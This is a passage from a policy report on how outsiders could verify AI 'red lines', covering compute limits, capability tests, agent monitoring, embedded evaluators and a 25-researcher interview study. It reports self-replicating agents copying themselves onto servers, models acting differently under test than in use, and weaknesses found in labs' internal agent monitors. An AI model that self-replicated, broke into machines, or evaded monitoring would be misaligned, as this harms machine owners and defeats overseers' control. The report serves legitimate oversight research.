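Computing power becomes a worse proxy for ability over time. If developers needed half as much of it each year to reach the same ability, a limit that was right one year would have to fall to a quarter of its value two years later, and four times as many chip owners might be able to reach the new limit. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models and give others time to prepare defences.

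Small models are a more immediate problem. The agent that copied itself from Canada to India in Palisade's experiment ran on a modest open-weight model, and each copy needed only one suitably equipped server. A limit set at thousands of chips would not cover it, and one low enough to do so would also cover much ordinary research. Limits on computing power can therefore serve as a crude cap on the largest projects, but they can't replace a ban on replication or on help with weapons.

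### Checking what a model can do

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for testing a foreign developer's model. The inspector must have the right model, neither side may steal the other's secrets, and the test must work.

Engineers can make progress on the first two. Some chips already offer a sealed mode, called confidential computing, in which two parties load encrypted files and run only a program both have approved. The developer could load its model and the inspector its questions, and only a result such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. The secrecy matters because a team at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which studied five families of possible agreements, treats protecting both sides' most important secrets as part of any ideal scheme. A digital signature could also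 confirm that the tested model was the one in use.

Better security doesn't ensure that the test works. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluators may be unable to assess many important properties of AI systems even after solving the security problems.

How much evaluators find in a test depends on how hard they try. A regulator who wanted comparable results would have to set a minimum level of effort, such as the number of attempts, the budget for each and the tools provided. The results would still show only what the evaluators could manage with those resources, and someone with more time might get further after the model's release.

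Models can also behave differently in tests than in use. OpenAI measured a hundredfold gap of this kind in its research model's readiness to attack infrastructure.

Tests can also become too easy. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, so the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR explained that the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so they could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its size, framing and coarse questions, and because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds up their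 work. It also thought the report overlooked the chance that research could speed up substantially at an earlier stage.

This episode gives a fair idea of how a capability limit on self-improvement would work. An inspector would ask for proof that the model was below the limit, the tests would be unable to provide it, and the argument would shift to how well the company had surveyed its staff. The episode also shows that an outsider with access to the evidence can reject a developer's reasoning, though METR had no authority to act on its objections.

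Another gap is timing, since outsiders have mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in saying this because it now does embedded work, but the dates support its argument.

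### Watching what a model does

Checking rules about conduct takes less theory, because an inspector looks for a forbidden act in the records. A developer can log what its agents do on its own servers and have automated monitors read the logs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that an outsider should ask whether such monitors cover all the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether somebody acts on the flags. OpenAI's monitoring arrangements before the Hugging Face attack fell short on coverage and response.

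Outsiders have found other vulnerabilities. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. METR reports that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI for three weeks and found a number of new ones. The inspections were effective, but their findings are a reason to doubt the monitors. If one or two people can find vulnerabilities in three weeks, a capable model working inside the company for months might find some too.

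Monitoring fails for copies that the developer doesn't control. Scher and Thiergart note that a rule on deployment requires inspectors to know about every running copy. They suggest keeping the weights in a secure data centre and watching it closely. Once someone steals or publishes the weights, there is no central record of the model's conduct. Baker and colleagues concede that only security features inside chips and taps between chips might catch a small deployment, and those methods aren't ready.

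The remaining source of evidence is the victims' records. A company whose server receives an unauthorised copy can keep its own logs, as Hugging Face did. This evidence doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, but it is available only after the intrusion, and many victims never look for it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can check a developer's procedures more completely than any other part of its conduct. They can read the safety case, see whether a manager signed it and ask staff whether they followed it. But an auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. Charnock and colleagues propose evaluators who work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Regulators already use on-site inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

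The proposal covers at least three subjects: how a company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions restrict them, and whether its models stay aligned throughout development. Evaluators could use internal systems, talk to staff and read incident reports, and the company would have to explain any refusal to provide information. The assessment would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if the company did not deal with them.

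Charnock and colleagues argue for permanent evaluators partly because earlier assessments had gaps. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. Permanent evaluators would already have agreed access and know the systems when something went wrong. But they may come across trade secrets by accident, and staff have to spend time helping them.

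Anthropic has gone some way towards this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees were working in its offices. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It may ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Organisations on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

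It is easier to place evaluators inside a laboratory than to make them independent of it. Anthropic had earlier named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they do other significant business. By that standard METR is a better choice than Accenture, though METR also works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

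Embedded evaluators would make several proposed limits easier to check because they could observe a model during training. They could notice, for example, that nobody reads the approvals that the Beijing line on self-improvement requires. But they have no power to stop a training run, and a company that wants to hide something can withdraw from the arrangement. A law could fix both problems by making access compulsory and sending the evaluators' findings to an authority that can act on them, as the European Commission can. Such an arrangement would be much harder between rival governments, since neither is likely to let the other's citizens work inside its leading laboratory.

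### What 25 AI researchers thought

People who build AI systems have also given their views on whether a red line could work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

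Twenty of the 25 put automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles and doubted that growth would be explosive. Company researchers said colleagues and leaders discussed the subject regularly. One doctoral student said raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

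Participants were divided on red lines, and even supporters expected trouble. Field and colleagues quote doubts from current and former company researchers and from the non-profits, so disbelief in the risk alone can't explain these doubts. The researchers named three obstacles.

- **Specification.** A forecaster at a non-profit said that the more concrete a red line is, the further it drifts from the danger behind it. A benchmark score is easy to check and may have little to do with runaway self-improvement, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry and is hard to measure.
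- **Verification and enforcement.** One company researcher called getting people to verify their compliance "a nightmare". Software has long helped to improve software, so it is unclear where self-improvement begins. Some participants thought that enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance.
- **Timing and competition.** A limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late has no effect. A company researcher expected that any threshold chosen now would look silly in hindsight.

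A former frontier-company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule doesn't take circumstances into account, so nobody can use them to argue for an exception. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds allow more judgment, but the companies can rewrite them.

Several of the sceptics preferred transparency, meaning compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research and more outside visibility into its internal models. That would be useful because half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep research-capable models internal.

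An interview study can show which objections informed people raise and how they reason, but not how common a view is among AI researchers. About one in seven of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal networks and recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and an AI model sorted the answers for the charts. The abstract describes participants as split on red lines, while the conclusion describes scepticism.

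Field and colleagues also asked a different question from the one campaigners ask. They defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response when crossed, which is closer to an alarm than to a prohibition. The interviews took place before the break-ins of 2026 and before Anthropic reported that Claude led a quarter of its research, so some participants may have changed their minds since, in either direction. Their objection about specification has held up well, because the same trade-off appears in limits on computing power and in exam scores used as a proxy for uplift.

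### Which lines an outsider could check

The sorting below is an inference from these studies and the experiments and incidents described earlier. "Today" means that an inspector with legal access to a company could use existing methods to check compliance.

| Proposed limit | When an outsider could check it | How, and what the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI must not pass for a human without disclosure | Today | Use the product; misses private deployments |
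| Humans must be able to shut a system down | Today, for copies the developer runs | Operate the switch; misses stolen or published copies |
| No break-ins or copying without the machine owner's consent | Today, after the event | Compare logs with permissions; misses acts that nobody recorded |
| No training run above a set size | Today at declared sites; with investment between rival states | Count chips and check records; misses small runs and hidden sites |
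| No system able to replicate or attack networks by itself | With investment | Standard tests on the authentic model; can prove a crossing but not its absence |
| No self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Only through process | Examine sign-offs and review times; can't say how much help is enough |
| No substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | Only through process | Review tests and safeguards; misses the real effect on attackers |
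| No undue gain in power | Only through process, apart from access beyond permission | Audit permissions; can't judge gains that the rules allow |
| No consistent deception of overseers | Only through process | Embedded evaluators and monitoring; misses the systems that deceive best |

The table omits the ban on AI control of nuclear launches because no government would let a rival's inspectors examine its command systems, however much money went into the technology.

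Investment would help most with the limits on training runs and on cyberattack ability. The rules there can be fairly precise, but the secure chips, trusted computers and realistic practice networks needed to check compliance are missing. Investment would help less with the line on weapons, because even a trial large enough to detect a doubling would not show whether a doubling was too much.

Today's checks also tend to find violations after they happen. That may be good enough for a copied AI model that an engineer can delete, but not for an engineered pandemic.
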